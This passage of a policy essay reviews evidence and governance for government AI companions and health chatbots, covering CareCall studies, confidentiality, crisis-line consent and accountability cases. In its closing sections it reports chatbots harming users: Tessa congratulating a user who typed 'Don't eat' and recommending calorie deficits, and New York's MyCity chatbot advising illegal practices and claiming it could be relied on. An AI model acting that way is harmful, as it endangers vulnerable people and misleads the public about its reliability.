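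*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in rural Pyeongchang that gave 100 frail older people a smart speaker that checked on them daily, an emergency button they could operate by voice, and five automated calls over six months. The program mainly aimed to reduce the burden on family caregivers, but their burden score barely changed, from 17.1 to 16.2 out of 88. The participants' depression scores fell by 1.7 points on the 27-point PHQ-9 questionnaire, and their anxiety also fell. They used the speaker on a median of 184 days out of 214. The emergency function went off three times, each time because the speaker had misheard somebody.

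A fall of 1.7 points does not by itself show a benefit, because people's scores often improve without treatment. In a trial of the chatbot Therabot, depressed people on the waiting list improved by 2.6 points on the same questionnaire in four weeks, though they had more room to improve because they started out more depressed than the people whose scores fell by 1.7 points.

Both studies also provide little evidence about people who didn't want the service. In Pyeongchang, researchers identified 556 people who met the frailty criterion and were either poor or living alone. They excluded 128 for hearing loss and 78 for cognitive impairment or terminal illness. Of the remaining 350, 250 refused. The results therefore cover only the minority who could hear the device and agreed to have it at home.

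*Who is left behind?*, a much larger study by Choi, Khor and colleagues in the rural city of Jeongeup, tracked 2,990 people who had agreed to receive CareCall. Each person got 12 or 13 calls over three months, and 11.2% of people never answered. People were more likely not to answer any calls if they had lower incomes, had more difficulty with everyday tasks or lived with others. Among the rest, those who were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression answered more of their calls, while smartphone owners answered fewer.

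People who live alone and feel low seem to want the calls, which is encouraging for a service aimed at isolated people. But the calls don't reach everybody in need, and somebody who can't get to the phone in time may need a visit more than anyone else on the list. The study didn't measure whether the calls helped, and it counted missed calls, not people who formally left the program. It does show, however, that an evaluation covering only people who regularly answer would leave out some of the poorest and frailest.

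Seoul National University has run a randomized trial that could provide stronger evidence. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), an entry in the public ISRCTN trial registry, describes its design. The participants were aged 65 and over and already receiving state care at one of four welfare centers. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either their usual care or usual care plus AI calls twice a week for 12 weeks. Usual care includes home visits and phone calls from staff. The main outcome is loneliness, measured with a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire. The AI service was built on an SK Telecom platform and was a competitor to CareCall.

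The trial has finished, but there are no results yet. ISRCTN lists a planned publication date of March 2027. The trial enrolled 400 participants against a target of 294, but the registry counts care workers as participants too, so there may be fewer older people than that. The team registered the trial in August 2025, after enrollment had closed, so the registration can't show that nobody changed the main outcome after seeing some of the data. Everyone kept their human care, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show that AI calls can replace visits.

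### What the trials show together

Researchers can pool small trials in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found only three randomized trials that measured loneliness, with 190 people in total. On average, people who got the technology ended up 0.67 standard deviations less lonely than the control groups (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). That would be a fairly large benefit if it were real.

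But the 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of 2.57 standard deviations to a harm of 1.23. Both ends are bigger than any plausible effect, so the trials don't show whether these devices help or hurt. The interval is this wide partly because the trials' results differed greatly and partly because there were only three trials. The method allows for uncertainty in estimating how much trials vary, and with three trials it multiplies the standard error by about 4.3, compared with about 2 in a large meta-analysis.

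The three trials also tested very different things. One used PARO, a robot seal that can't hold a conversation, in group sessions in Taiwan. One put a robot in British care homes for two weeks. Only the third, in which 50 Americans used a voice system for 12 weeks, closely resembles a daily care call, so the pooled result isn't evidence that AI calls don't work.

The evidence on depression was firmer. Seven trials showed a small benefit of 0.25 standard deviations, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.02 to 0.48). The benefit came mainly from programs that trained memory and thinking. Programs designed for companionship showed almost no effect (0.07), although the interval was wide enough to include a moderate benefit. A government that buys a companion to treat depression is therefore relying mainly on results from memory and thinking programs.

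The results of a second meta-analysis look more favourable. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, pooled ten studies of older people without dementia and found that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52. Too few studies had usable control groups, so the researchers compared the same people before and after using the technology. Loneliness might have eased without it, and the interval doesn't account for that possibility. No study had assessors who didn't know who had used the technology, and only one of the 17 in the wider review used a large language model.

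Some controlled evidence favors newer devices. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom got an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the group with the robot. The result is promising, but 30 people per group is a very small sample.

The evidence for human phone calls is stronger. In a randomized trial by Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), briefly trained laypeople phoned older clients of a Meals on Wheels charity for four weeks. Loneliness, depression and anxiety improved compared with a group that got no calls. Psychiatric News' *Brief lay delivered phone interventions can reduce loneliness among older adults* reported that phone sessions led by lay counselors, including older volunteers, also reduced loneliness in a Hong Kong trial published in February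 2026. Critics who want money for people rather than software can reasonably point to these trials. Having people call everyone over 65 daily would be unaffordable, but calling the loneliest a few times a week might be affordable.

### Benefit and dependence in two chatbot trials

Two trials from 2025 tested chatbots based on large language models on adults of all ages. Neither chatbot came from a government, but both are closer to what governments are now buying than most of the robots in the meta-analyses are.

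Researchers at Dartmouth College designed Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a trial of it in NEJM AI. They recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, then randomly gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among people with depression, average scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group. Four weeks later, the total falls were 7.9 and 4.2. The difference of roughly 3.5 points, or about 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations, is large for a mental health treatment.

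The Therabot trial is the best evidence that a conversational AI can relieve depression, but it compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is an easier test than a comparison with human therapists or an ordinary chatbot. People who know they will get treatment soon may put off looking for other help, and people who have just got a new app may expect to feel better. Staff also read the conversations, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians, which is what the health-line model proposes. A government that bought the software without the staff couldn't count on the same result.

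In the other trial, which looked for harm, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

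The trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. The researchers did randomly assign each person a type of voice and conversation, but the effects of these were smaller and less consistent than the association with heavy use. Voice seemed to do better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but also less dependent. Since everybody used ChatGPT, the trial couldn't show whether using it was better than not using it.

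Even so, a public service should take the link between heavy use and loneliness seriously. The chatbot may be harming its heaviest users by making them lonelier, or lonely people may use it more, in which case long conversations show which people most need a human visitor. In either case, the operator should contact the heaviest users and should not treat rising usage as evidence of success.

### A trial before wide release

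A government that wants to offer a companion could find out within about a year whether it helps. It would recruit older people who say they are lonely and want the service, then randomly assign them to three groups.

| Group | What people get | What the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | The visits and services they already have | How people do without the assistant |
| AI calls | Usual care plus calls from the assistant | Whether the assistant adds anything |
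| Human calls | Usual care plus equally frequent calls from trained volunteers | What the state gives up by choosing software |

A trial needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but worth having from a cheap service. If a fifth drop out, the trial needs to enroll 500 per group, or 1,500 across the three groups. Showing that AI calls are nearly as good as human ones would probably take more people, since the difference between those two groups is likely to be smaller.

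The main outcome should be a standard loneliness score after six months, since a four-week result could reflect the novelty of the device. An interviewer who doesn't know which group each person is in should ask the questions, without involvement from the assistant or its supplier. The interviewer should also ask how many people each person saw or phoned in the past week, to detect any loss of social contact. Everyone should be interviewed again about a month after the calls end, when anyone who had come to depend on them would probably be doing worst.

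The analysis has to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even people who never answer the calls. If the researchers dropped the one in nine who didn't answer in Jeongeup, the AI group would lose some of its poorest and frailest members while the control group kept theirs, and the assistant would look better than it was. The trial also shouldn't screen out people with hearing loss or mild dementia if the government plans to offer them the service later. They could use an amplified phone or a text version.

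Officials should publish the plan before anyone enrolls, including what result would stop the release. A sensible rule would be to go ahead only if the AI group is less lonely than the usual-care group and sees other people just as often. The government should also wait for the results before signing a national contract or announcing a launch date. The launch date for 111 was set before the evaluation was finished, and by the time the results came out, they were of little use.

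A trial of this size would miss rare but serious harm. If none of the 500 people in the AI group came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or about 3,000 people in a service with 500,000 users. The government should therefore release the service district by district, in an order decided by lottery. Researchers could then compare suicides, emergency visits and ambulance journeys between districts that have the service and those still waiting, much as the Sheffield team did. The government could stop the release partway if the results were bad, and otherwise every district would eventually get the service.

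The software will also change during the trial. The Seoul trial's results are due about 18 months after its calls ended, and suppliers will have replaced the model several times by then. A trial therefore can't certify an assistant permanently, but it can establish whether regular calls under a given set of rules help people. After that, the operator could test each new model on a random tenth of willing users for a few weeks and compare their loneliness and distress with those of the other willing users before switching everyone else.

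An assistant that directs patients to care needs a different trial, one that measures whether they went to the right place. England has a good opportunity to run one because the NHS App tool will reach some patients well before the national rollout. NHS England could choose by lottery which family doctors' practices get it first. Researchers could then use hospital records to count how many patients in each group needed emergency care within a week of being told to see a pharmacist or look after themselves.

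## Will people's conversations stay confidential?

A trial can only measure an assistant's effects on people who agree to talk to it. Some of the people who most need a government assistant will first want to know who else can hear them. Public broadcasters have rarely faced that question. The BBC knows which households have paid for a license, but it can't hear what listeners say to their radios. Broadcasting law would therefore give a new corporation little guidance on keeping conversations confidential.

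Callers tell health line staff about overdoses, affairs and violent husbands, and health services have had decades to work out who may listen to a recording and when a counselor may break confidentiality. A health service could apply those rules to an AI assistant, but it would face the same disagreements about them.

### Who listens to a care call

The best account of who hears people's conversations with a government-provided AI companion comes from South Korea. For *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (2023), Jo, Epstein and colleagues observed focus groups with 14 users of the companion, CareCall, in Seoul. They also interviewed five users, five workers who monitored the calls and ten Naver developers.

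After each two- or three-minute call, software rates the person's meals, sleep, general health, outings and exercise as positive, negative or unknown. It also raises an emergency alert if the person mentions something like chest pain or trouble breathing. The results appear on a web dashboard, where the workers responsible for that person can play the recording. The dashboard flags anyone who hasn't answered for two weeks, according to Kang, in *Naver Officially Launches 'Clova Care Call'*.

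In most municipalities, public officers listen to the calls, but for its 2022 pilot, Seoul hired 14 part-time workers through a social enterprise for retired people. The workers who were interviewed each followed 20 to 28 of the 301 users. A worker who heard that somebody was skipping meals had to tell the team and phone the person. If that call also raised concerns, the worker wrote a report for the officials who provided the person's care. A quality manager at Naver, the supplier, also monitored call logs.

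This monitoring can save a life. Asia Economy's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half* reports that a welfare officer in the city of Suncheon noticed signs of illness in what a user said on a call, visited, and found that the user had cirrhosis and needed emergency treatment. But CareCall doesn't call for help automatically. Many users in Seoul wanted it to, including one who had signed up for every kind of check-up call available for fear of dying alone. The developers refused because they didn't trust the software to catch every emergency. Help through CareCall therefore depends on when a worker next checks the dashboard.

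For these users, the purpose of the service is to have somebody listen. In a survey of 99 users in Busan that Naver published in 2022, 95% said the calls made them feel safer from accidents. Naver promised in the same announcement that "this process doesn't collect any user data during conversations". This seems to describe how Naver made its training dialogues, since officials receive a report after each call, but an older person could easily think it meant that nobody keeps a record.

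Everyone in the pilot had agreed to take part, but the officers who recommended CareCall also provided participants' social care, and 87% of the Seoul users received a state benefit for people on very low incomes. A man who mentions a cash job during a call is telling the local government that provides his care. Jo and colleagues report no case of an official using a call against anyone. People can also refuse to take part, as most of those eligible for the similar program in rural Pyeongchang did.

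### What memory adds

In September 2022 Naver added long-term memory to CareCall. Software now summarizes what a person has said about health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited, and CareCall can bring these up in the next call. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 576 calls to 66 people with memory and 676 calls to 81 people without it. Users gave details about their health roughly 59 times per 100 calls with memory and 27 times per 100 without it. One man complained in his fourth call that he was talking to an answering machine, but by the ninth he was telling it about his psychiatric medication.

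The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, the groups used CareCall at different times of the year, and the team left out 27 people whose calls never drew on the memory. Several of the researchers worked for Naver. But a gap in that direction is plausible, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI mental health support, also cites studies in which people began to disclose personal concerns once they trusted a chatbot. This weakens the consent people give when they sign up. The man, for example, agreed to be recorded months before he could have known what he would say.

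CareCall's memory made other users more guarded. A 65-year-old man found it too personal to be asked which blood pressure medicine he took, so he usually said he was doing alright. The older version had also recorded calls, and officials could already listen to them, but the questions now reminded him of this. An 81-year-old woman in the same study loved those questions and said that even a family can't remember everything.

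A short summary can be as sensitive as a full recording. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT logs, found that the chatbot's memory disproportionately kept high-risk diagnostic details from conversations about health. An official would need minutes to listen to one call but could search the summaries of CareCall's 30,000 users for "psychiatric medication" in a second.

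### When a counselor may break a confidence

Confidentiality is hardest for crisis lines, because a person may die if a counselor keeps their secret. Under the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counselors ask about suicide in every conversation. If somebody is in immediate danger, the counselor must first try to agree with them on the least intrusive way to keep them safe. If this fails, or if an attempt has already begun and the person won't cooperate, the counselor must call emergency services, even without consent. A supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

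The 988 Lifeline (2024) defends this policy by arguing that people are usually ambivalent about dying until the end, and that calling a suicide prevention line is a sign of ambivalence. The record of an earlier American network supports the policy. Researchers who monitored its calls in 2003 and 2004 found that counselors sent emergency help in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress, and started no rescue in ten cases. The Lifeline created its first rules on imminent risk in response to those findings.

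Crisis lines rarely call emergency services. Crisis Now's *Crisis Line Imminent Risk Data* (2025) reports 98,191 dispatches in 5.26 million calls (1.87%), though it pools sources that cover overlapping periods and may count some calls twice. Whether callers consented is less clear. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) analyzed the same figures for Vibrant, which ran the line.

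| Outcome in Drapeau's largest dataset (1.97 million calls) | Calls | Share of dispatches |
|---|---|---|
| Help sent with the caller's consent | 16,779 | 43% |
| Help sent without consent | 16,402 | 42% |
| Help sent, but responders couldn't find the person | 5,578 | 14% |

Counselors sent help without consent in at least 8 of every 1,000 calls. 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers texters and chatters* tells the public that over half of dispatches happen with consent. In Drapeau's largest dataset, that is true only if people who could not be found are excluded.

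Callers also can't predict how a particular center will react. Among four centers that reported data for 2007, one sent emergency services for 0.5% of its calls and another for 8.5%. Drapeau also cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would have to go to hospital and 23% that they might end up in jail.

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to sending help without callers' consent. The organization's own crisis line calls emergency services only if the caller explicitly agrees. Nearly 90% of the participants in its study didn't want contact with emergency services, according to WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024). A campaigning group's study probably attracted people with bad experiences, so this figure doesn't measure what most callers want.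 Either policy harms people who are hard to count, because a line that waits for consent will lose some callers who have stopped answering, and some people who fear the police will never call a line that overrides refusal.

With an AI assistant, the question of whether to break confidentiality would come up far more often, because software can look for danger in every conversation. Suppose a service holds 100,000 conversations in an evening and 100 of the people are in immediate danger. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 90 real warnings and 999 false ones. Sending the police each time would be indefensible, so a trained person would have to read the flagged conversations first. In this example, a stranger would read the private conversations of about 1,000 people who were in no danger every evening.

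Requiring a government login would also reduce anonymity. 988 routes calls by the caller's approximate location, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. An assistant with a government login would already have the person's name and perhaps their address. Responders could find someone faster, but nobody could use the service without identifying themselves.

### Three cases of reuse

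People who accept that a counselor may send an ambulance have not agreed to every other use of what they say. None of the cases below involved a government AI assistant, so applying them to one is an inference.

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers support people in distress by text message. In 2018 it set up a company, Loris, to sell software that helps customer service staff handle difficult conversations. It gave Loris data from crisis conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line argued that texters had agreed to its terms of service, but within days it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had. A public corporation funded partly by selling other products, as Brandon Jackson proposes, would face a similar temptation to use its users' conversations to develop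 those products.

In the British case, NHS Digital, which held central patient data for England, gave the Home Office the addresses of people immigration officers wanted to trace, but no medical details. An agreement governing this took effect in January 2017, though the Home Office had already made 8,127 requests in the first 11 months of 2016, which led it to 5,854 people. Doctors and Parliament's health committee objected that sick people would avoid seeking care. Ministers replied that users of a taxpayer-funded service couldn't reasonably expect the government to keep such details from its other officials. In May 2018 the government limited the requests to serious criminals, and NHS Digital withdrew from the agreement that November.

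In June 2025 the US health department gave immigration authorities the personal data of people in several states, including California, who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The Associated Press reported that Medicaid officials had objected that the transfer was illegal, but advisers to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. overruled them and gave them 54 minutes to comply. In July a new agreement gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement access to data on all of the roughly 79 million enrollees. Twenty states sued, and in August a federal judge blocked the use of their enrollees' data for immigration enforcement. In December the judge let the authorities have basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information.

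### Why the people most in need stay away

Reusing people's conversations does most of its harm by keeping people from making contact at all. People confide in a service if the help seems worth more than the possible loss multiplied by the chance of it happening. Suppose a woman without legal status thinks deportation would be 10,000 times as bad as getting no advice about her chest pains. A one in 10,000 chance that the service will report her is enough to keep her silent, while a citizen with the same pain doesn't face that risk and will ask. A rumor that the service reports people therefore drives away people without legal status, parents who fear losing their children and people who use illegal drugs, while most other users stay. Many of those who leave already avoid doctors for the same reason, so they have the fewest other places to get help.

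They also can't check how likely a service is to share their information. The woman knows only what she has heard about the government as a whole, so a transfer of insurance data can put her off a crisis line that has never given anyone's name to immigration officers. *Voices from the Field* (Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago report on emergency lines, describes a growing fear of both 911 and 988 among some marginalized people. Ending the transfer may not bring people back, since they may hear about the agreement but never about its withdrawal.

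Managers are unlikely to notice when people avoid the service or hold things back. Usage figures and satisfaction surveys leave out people who never called, and some who do use the service won't be open with it. When the 65-year-old CareCall user says he is doing alright to avoid a question about his medicine, the software may rate his health as positive, which gives officials a false reason not to worry about him.

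### What would protect them

Collecting nothing is the surest protection, and GOV.UK Chat's filter goes part of the way, but a companion that kept nothing would be much less safe. The officer in Suncheon would have had no call to review, and an auditor would have no conversations to sample. Jo and colleagues see the same problem in letting users delete their history, since someone with a serious illness might erase the only sign of it. The assistant could still offer to connect a person to a counselor during a conversation if they said outright that they wanted to die, but it would miss someone whose appetite and sleep got slightly worse each week. The protection would also depend on the supplier keeping nothing.

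With separate storage, one organization holds the conversations under code numbers, and another holds the list that links the numbers to people. In an emergency, staff ask the second organization to identify the person. This might take a few minutes, which could matter after an overdose, and a nurse who takes over a conversation wouldn't see the person's medicines until the answer came. But an order like the one to the Medicaid agency would work only if both organizations obeyed it. That protection mostly disappears if both answer to the same minister. Separation also doesn't prevent uses that don't need names, such as the one Loris made.

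Medical confidentiality interferes least with care, because clinicians treating the same person can share what they need to know. Most patients also already understand it. However, clinicians may generally disclose information to prevent serious harm, and courts can order them to disclose it. Medical confidentiality also restricts clinicians more firmly than it restricts the use of the databases around them. In the British case, a central agency passed on the addresses to the Home Office, so no doctor had to. Confidentiality may also cover a conversation only if the service counts as health care, which favors the health-line model even though that model tends to treat everyone as a patient.

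A law could forbid anyone who holds the conversations from using them for other purposes. Congress passed such a law for addiction treatment in the early 1970s, because drug users would avoid clinics if the police could read their files. Prosecutors still can't use those records against a patient without the patient's consent or a special court order. Clinics can keep full notes, so the law does little to disrupt continuity of care. A law for assistants could also let staff send help to someone in immediate danger.

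Confidentiality is hardest to protect when other people's safety is at risk. The addiction rules let clinics report suspected child abuse, and lawmakers would surely want the same exception for an assistant. But this would give a mother who drinks in the evenings a reason not to mention it. An exception limited to serious and immediate danger to a child would probably deter fewer parents than a general duty to report concerns.

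A statute can also fail to keep data confidential. The Medicaid law already limited the use of enrollees' data to running the program, but the government relied on an older immigration law that requires federal agencies to share what they know about where non-citizens live. The judge accepted this for the basic details. A law against sharing people's conversations with assistants would therefore have to state that it overrides other laws. Even then, a later legislature could repeal it. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and the Census Bureau then gave other agencies information about where Japanese Americans lived. Deleting old conversations is therefore the only way to protect them from a future government.

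For a companion, a statutory bar combined with early deletion is probably best. The operator could keep recordings for about 30 days, so that staff have time to follow up a warning and an auditor can take a sample. After that it would keep only a short summary that the user could read, correct or erase. People who want officials to listen, like the CareCall users who fear dying alone, could choose closer monitoring. Before the first conversation, everyone should hear in two or three plain sentences who may listen and when the service will send help without asking. A link to the terms of service isn't enough, because hardly anyone reads them in a crisis.

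## Who answers when the assistant causes harm?

Deleting old conversations protects people from a future government, but it can also destroy evidence of a mistake. Someone who followed an assistant's bad advice, or whose child died after it, will want to know what the assistant wrote, why, and who will put things right. Broadcasters and health lines both have ways to answer these questions. The health lines' methods suit an assistant better because their conversations are also private, but some ideas from broadcasting are useful too.

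### Complaining about a broadcast

People who object to a BBC program normally must complain to the BBC first. According to Ofcom (2017, updated November 2026), they can get two replies from the BBC, then appeal to its Executive Complaints Unit, and then go to Ofcom. Ofcom publishes its decisions and can fine the BBC for serious or repeated breaches of its rules. It can step in earlier if the material may cause physical harm or harm children, and it can investigate without any complaint. If lawmakers copied the exception for harmful material, a regulator could step in early on most serious complaints about a health assistant.

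Ofcom's *A Mystery Shopping Exercise of the BBC First Complaints Process* (2024) acknowledged that handling complaints before Ofcom does gives the BBC "a unique and material advantage" over other broadcasters. Since December 2025 Ofcom has therefore also had to review a representative sample of the BBC complaints unit's rulings that nobody appealed. A government assistant would need this kind of review even more, because many people who got a bad answer would never know it was bad.

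Ofcom can also make the BBC correct a mistake on the channel where it made it. In February 2025 BBC2 showed a documentary about children in Gaza without disclosing that the boy who narrated it was the son of an official in the Hamas-run government. Ofcom ruled in its *Decision* that this was materially misleading, and ordered BBC2 to broadcast the findings at the same hour that November. Nine months is slow, but the program was no longer on air, whereas a faulty assistant would have kept repeating its error until somebody stopped it.

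Regulation has also lagged behind the technology. Ofcom had regulated BBC programs for nine years before it could enforce any rules on the BBC's websites and apps, where it could give only a non-binding opinion. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) introduced an enforceable code in November, but the code might not cover a chatbot. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) on the code included text that the BBC provides online, but excluded interactive content with no direct link to a public service. The rules also refer to "an online item", which fits a public article better than a reply that one person saw.

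### What independence can hide

Protecting broadcasters from interference also lets them keep secrets. Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover information the BBC holds for journalism, art or literature. In 2003, after complaints about its coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the BBC asked Malcolm Balen for an internal review of that coverage. Steven Sugar asked to see the report in 2005, and the BBC refused. In 2012, after Sugar had died, the UK Supreme Court ruled for the BBC in *Sugar v British Broadcasting Corporation*. Four of the five judges held that the Act doesn't cover a document the BBC holds even partly for journalism. They reasoned that broadcasters must be free to gather and edit news without disclosing how they do it.

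Parliament's committees can question the BBC's leaders, but they need to know what to ask about. In November 2025 a newspaper published a leaked memo in which a former adviser made several criticisms of the BBC, including of how a program had edited a speech by Donald Trump. The director-general resigned within a week, and MPs questioned the chair later that month. Without the leak, the exemption would probably have kept the memo private.

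A corporation that ran an assistant could argue that every answer is editorial work. The public might then be unable to obtain the assistant's system prompt, its test results or the corporation's review of a dangerous answer. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the freedom of information exemption to journalism and stating that it doesn't cover safety records. The health service already works more like this. It doesn't normally publish its investigations of individual deaths, but people can obtain them through freedom of information requests.

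### William Mead and the 111 script

England has several ways to hold its health service to account for harm. Staff report serious incidents, and the organizations involved investigate them. The Care Quality Commission inspects providers of the 111 helpline. A patient unhappy with the reply to a complaint can go to an ombudsman, who can recommend an apology or a payment. Coroners investigate deaths that seem unnatural or have no known cause, and must write to anyone who could prevent similar deaths.

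These routes don't guarantee that other services will learn from a death. In June 2014 the ombudsman reported that Sam Morrish, a three-year-old in Devon, had died of sepsis after errors by four services, including the NHS Direct phone line. Six months later William Mead, aged 12 months, died of sepsis in neighboring Cornwall.

William had been coughing for weeks, and on Friday, December 12, a family doctor found a temperature of 40°C but didn't send him to hospital. His mother, Melissa, phoned 111 the next afternoon. NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) reconstructs the 14-minute call from the recording and a transcript. The handler, who had no clinical training, chose the questions for vomiting. When asked if William was limp or floppy, Melissa said that he wasn't floppy, but that if you picked up his arm it just flopped down. The handler didn't ask anything further.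 William's temperature had dropped sharply, which can be a sign of sepsis, but the Pathways software had no question that would detect such a drop.

The software recommended a conversation with a clinician within six hours. A doctor phoned less than three hours later, but William was asleep and the doctor couldn't see his records. His mother found him the next morning, no longer breathing. The panel concluded that he would probably have survived if any of several people had acted differently, so the software was one cause among many. A clinician on the first call might have recognized that the crying in the background came from a child in distress.

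The NHS stopped investigating because it thought William had died of natural causes, and started again only after an inquest in June 2015 found missed opportunities. The panel said the full story emerged because his parents persisted. The first results came out in January 2016, and Health Secretary Jeremy Hunt apologized to the family in the House of Commons the same day (Parallel Parliament, *William Mead*, 2016). He accepted that the problems with 111 were national.

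NHS England (2016) then delayed the next release of Pathways to change its questions. For babies and toddlers, the software would ask whether a severely ill child had cold hands or feet. If a child under one was cool or clammy, the least urgent option handlers could choose would be an emergency department within an hour. For children aged one to five, signs of confusion would lead to care within two hours. Handlers would also pass more complex calls to clinicians. The rule for children under one would not have covered William, who had turned one 16 days before the call. The other changes might have helped him.

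Investigators could do this because the script was fixed. They compared the recording with the script's questions and found what was missing, and the NHS added it for every caller. A language model has no such script, so an investigator would need the conversation, the system prompt, the approved sources and the exact version of the model. They would also have to repeat the conversation many times to learn how often it goes wrong. If the supplier had retired that version, nobody could run the test.

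### Tessa, a chatbot that changed

In spring 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close the helpline it had run for more than 20 years and direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in the year before it closed, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The decision was partly due to concern about legal liability, which managers said crisis calls had increased. Staff had just unionized, but NEDA denied that this was the reason.

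Psychologists had written Tessa's replies in advance so that it couldn't "go off the rails", as Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of its designers, put it. The script still had problems, and *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) described some of them before NEDA promoted Tessa. When Tessa asked one user for a healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them.

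In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for free, added a feature that let the chatbot write new answers. Its chief executive told NPR that NEDA's contract covered this as part of a "systems upgrade". NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told the charity about the feature and that NEDA would not have approved it, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* complicates both accounts by noting that Tessa, which its researchers called rule-based, already included a proprietary AI algorithm.

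In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over chips. Cass said the wording came from the script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. The wording was removed, but Tessa stayed online. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help. It suggested she lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. It also recommended calipers for measuring body fat, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*.

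*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports Maxwell's claim that NEDA first called the complaint a lie on social media, then deleted the post after seeing screenshots. It reports that a psychologist also reproduced the fault. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, and NEDA and Cass apologized. But it is unclear how many people got similar advice, and no public body had a clear duty to find out or to decide whose account of the upgrade was right.

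Scripted chatbots remain an option for subjects as sensitive as body image and eating disorders, and when a scripted reply does harm, an investigator can at least find out who wrote it. One such chatbot, JEM, now runs in Australia and Canada. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction among its users, but it is a survey rather than a trial.

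### MyCity, a chatbot that stayed online

In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, its website for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024 the news sites The Markup and THE CITY showed that it gave advice that would break the law if followed. It told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and it told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

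New York City left its malfunctioning AI chatbot online (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it and make it the best in the world. Officials added a warning not to treat its replies as professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could rely on it for such advice, it said yes (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). A year later, the city expanded the chatbot to cover general government services.

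New York City's elected auditor, the Comptroller, examined the city's MyCity chatbot in 2025. The agency that ran it said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. Auditors found that the agency had left out some of the questions people asked, and that accuracy for August 2025 was 84.8% to 92.7% when all of them were counted. Of the 70 people who rated an answer that July and August, 50 were unhappy with it, but this is weak evidence because people asked more than 2,200 questions. When auditors asked the same question twice, the chatbot refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) made seven recommendations, and the agency rejected all of them.

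The chatbot was shut down because of an election. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and closed it to save about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the news coverage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot was offline by February 4, 22 months after reporters had exposed its faults.

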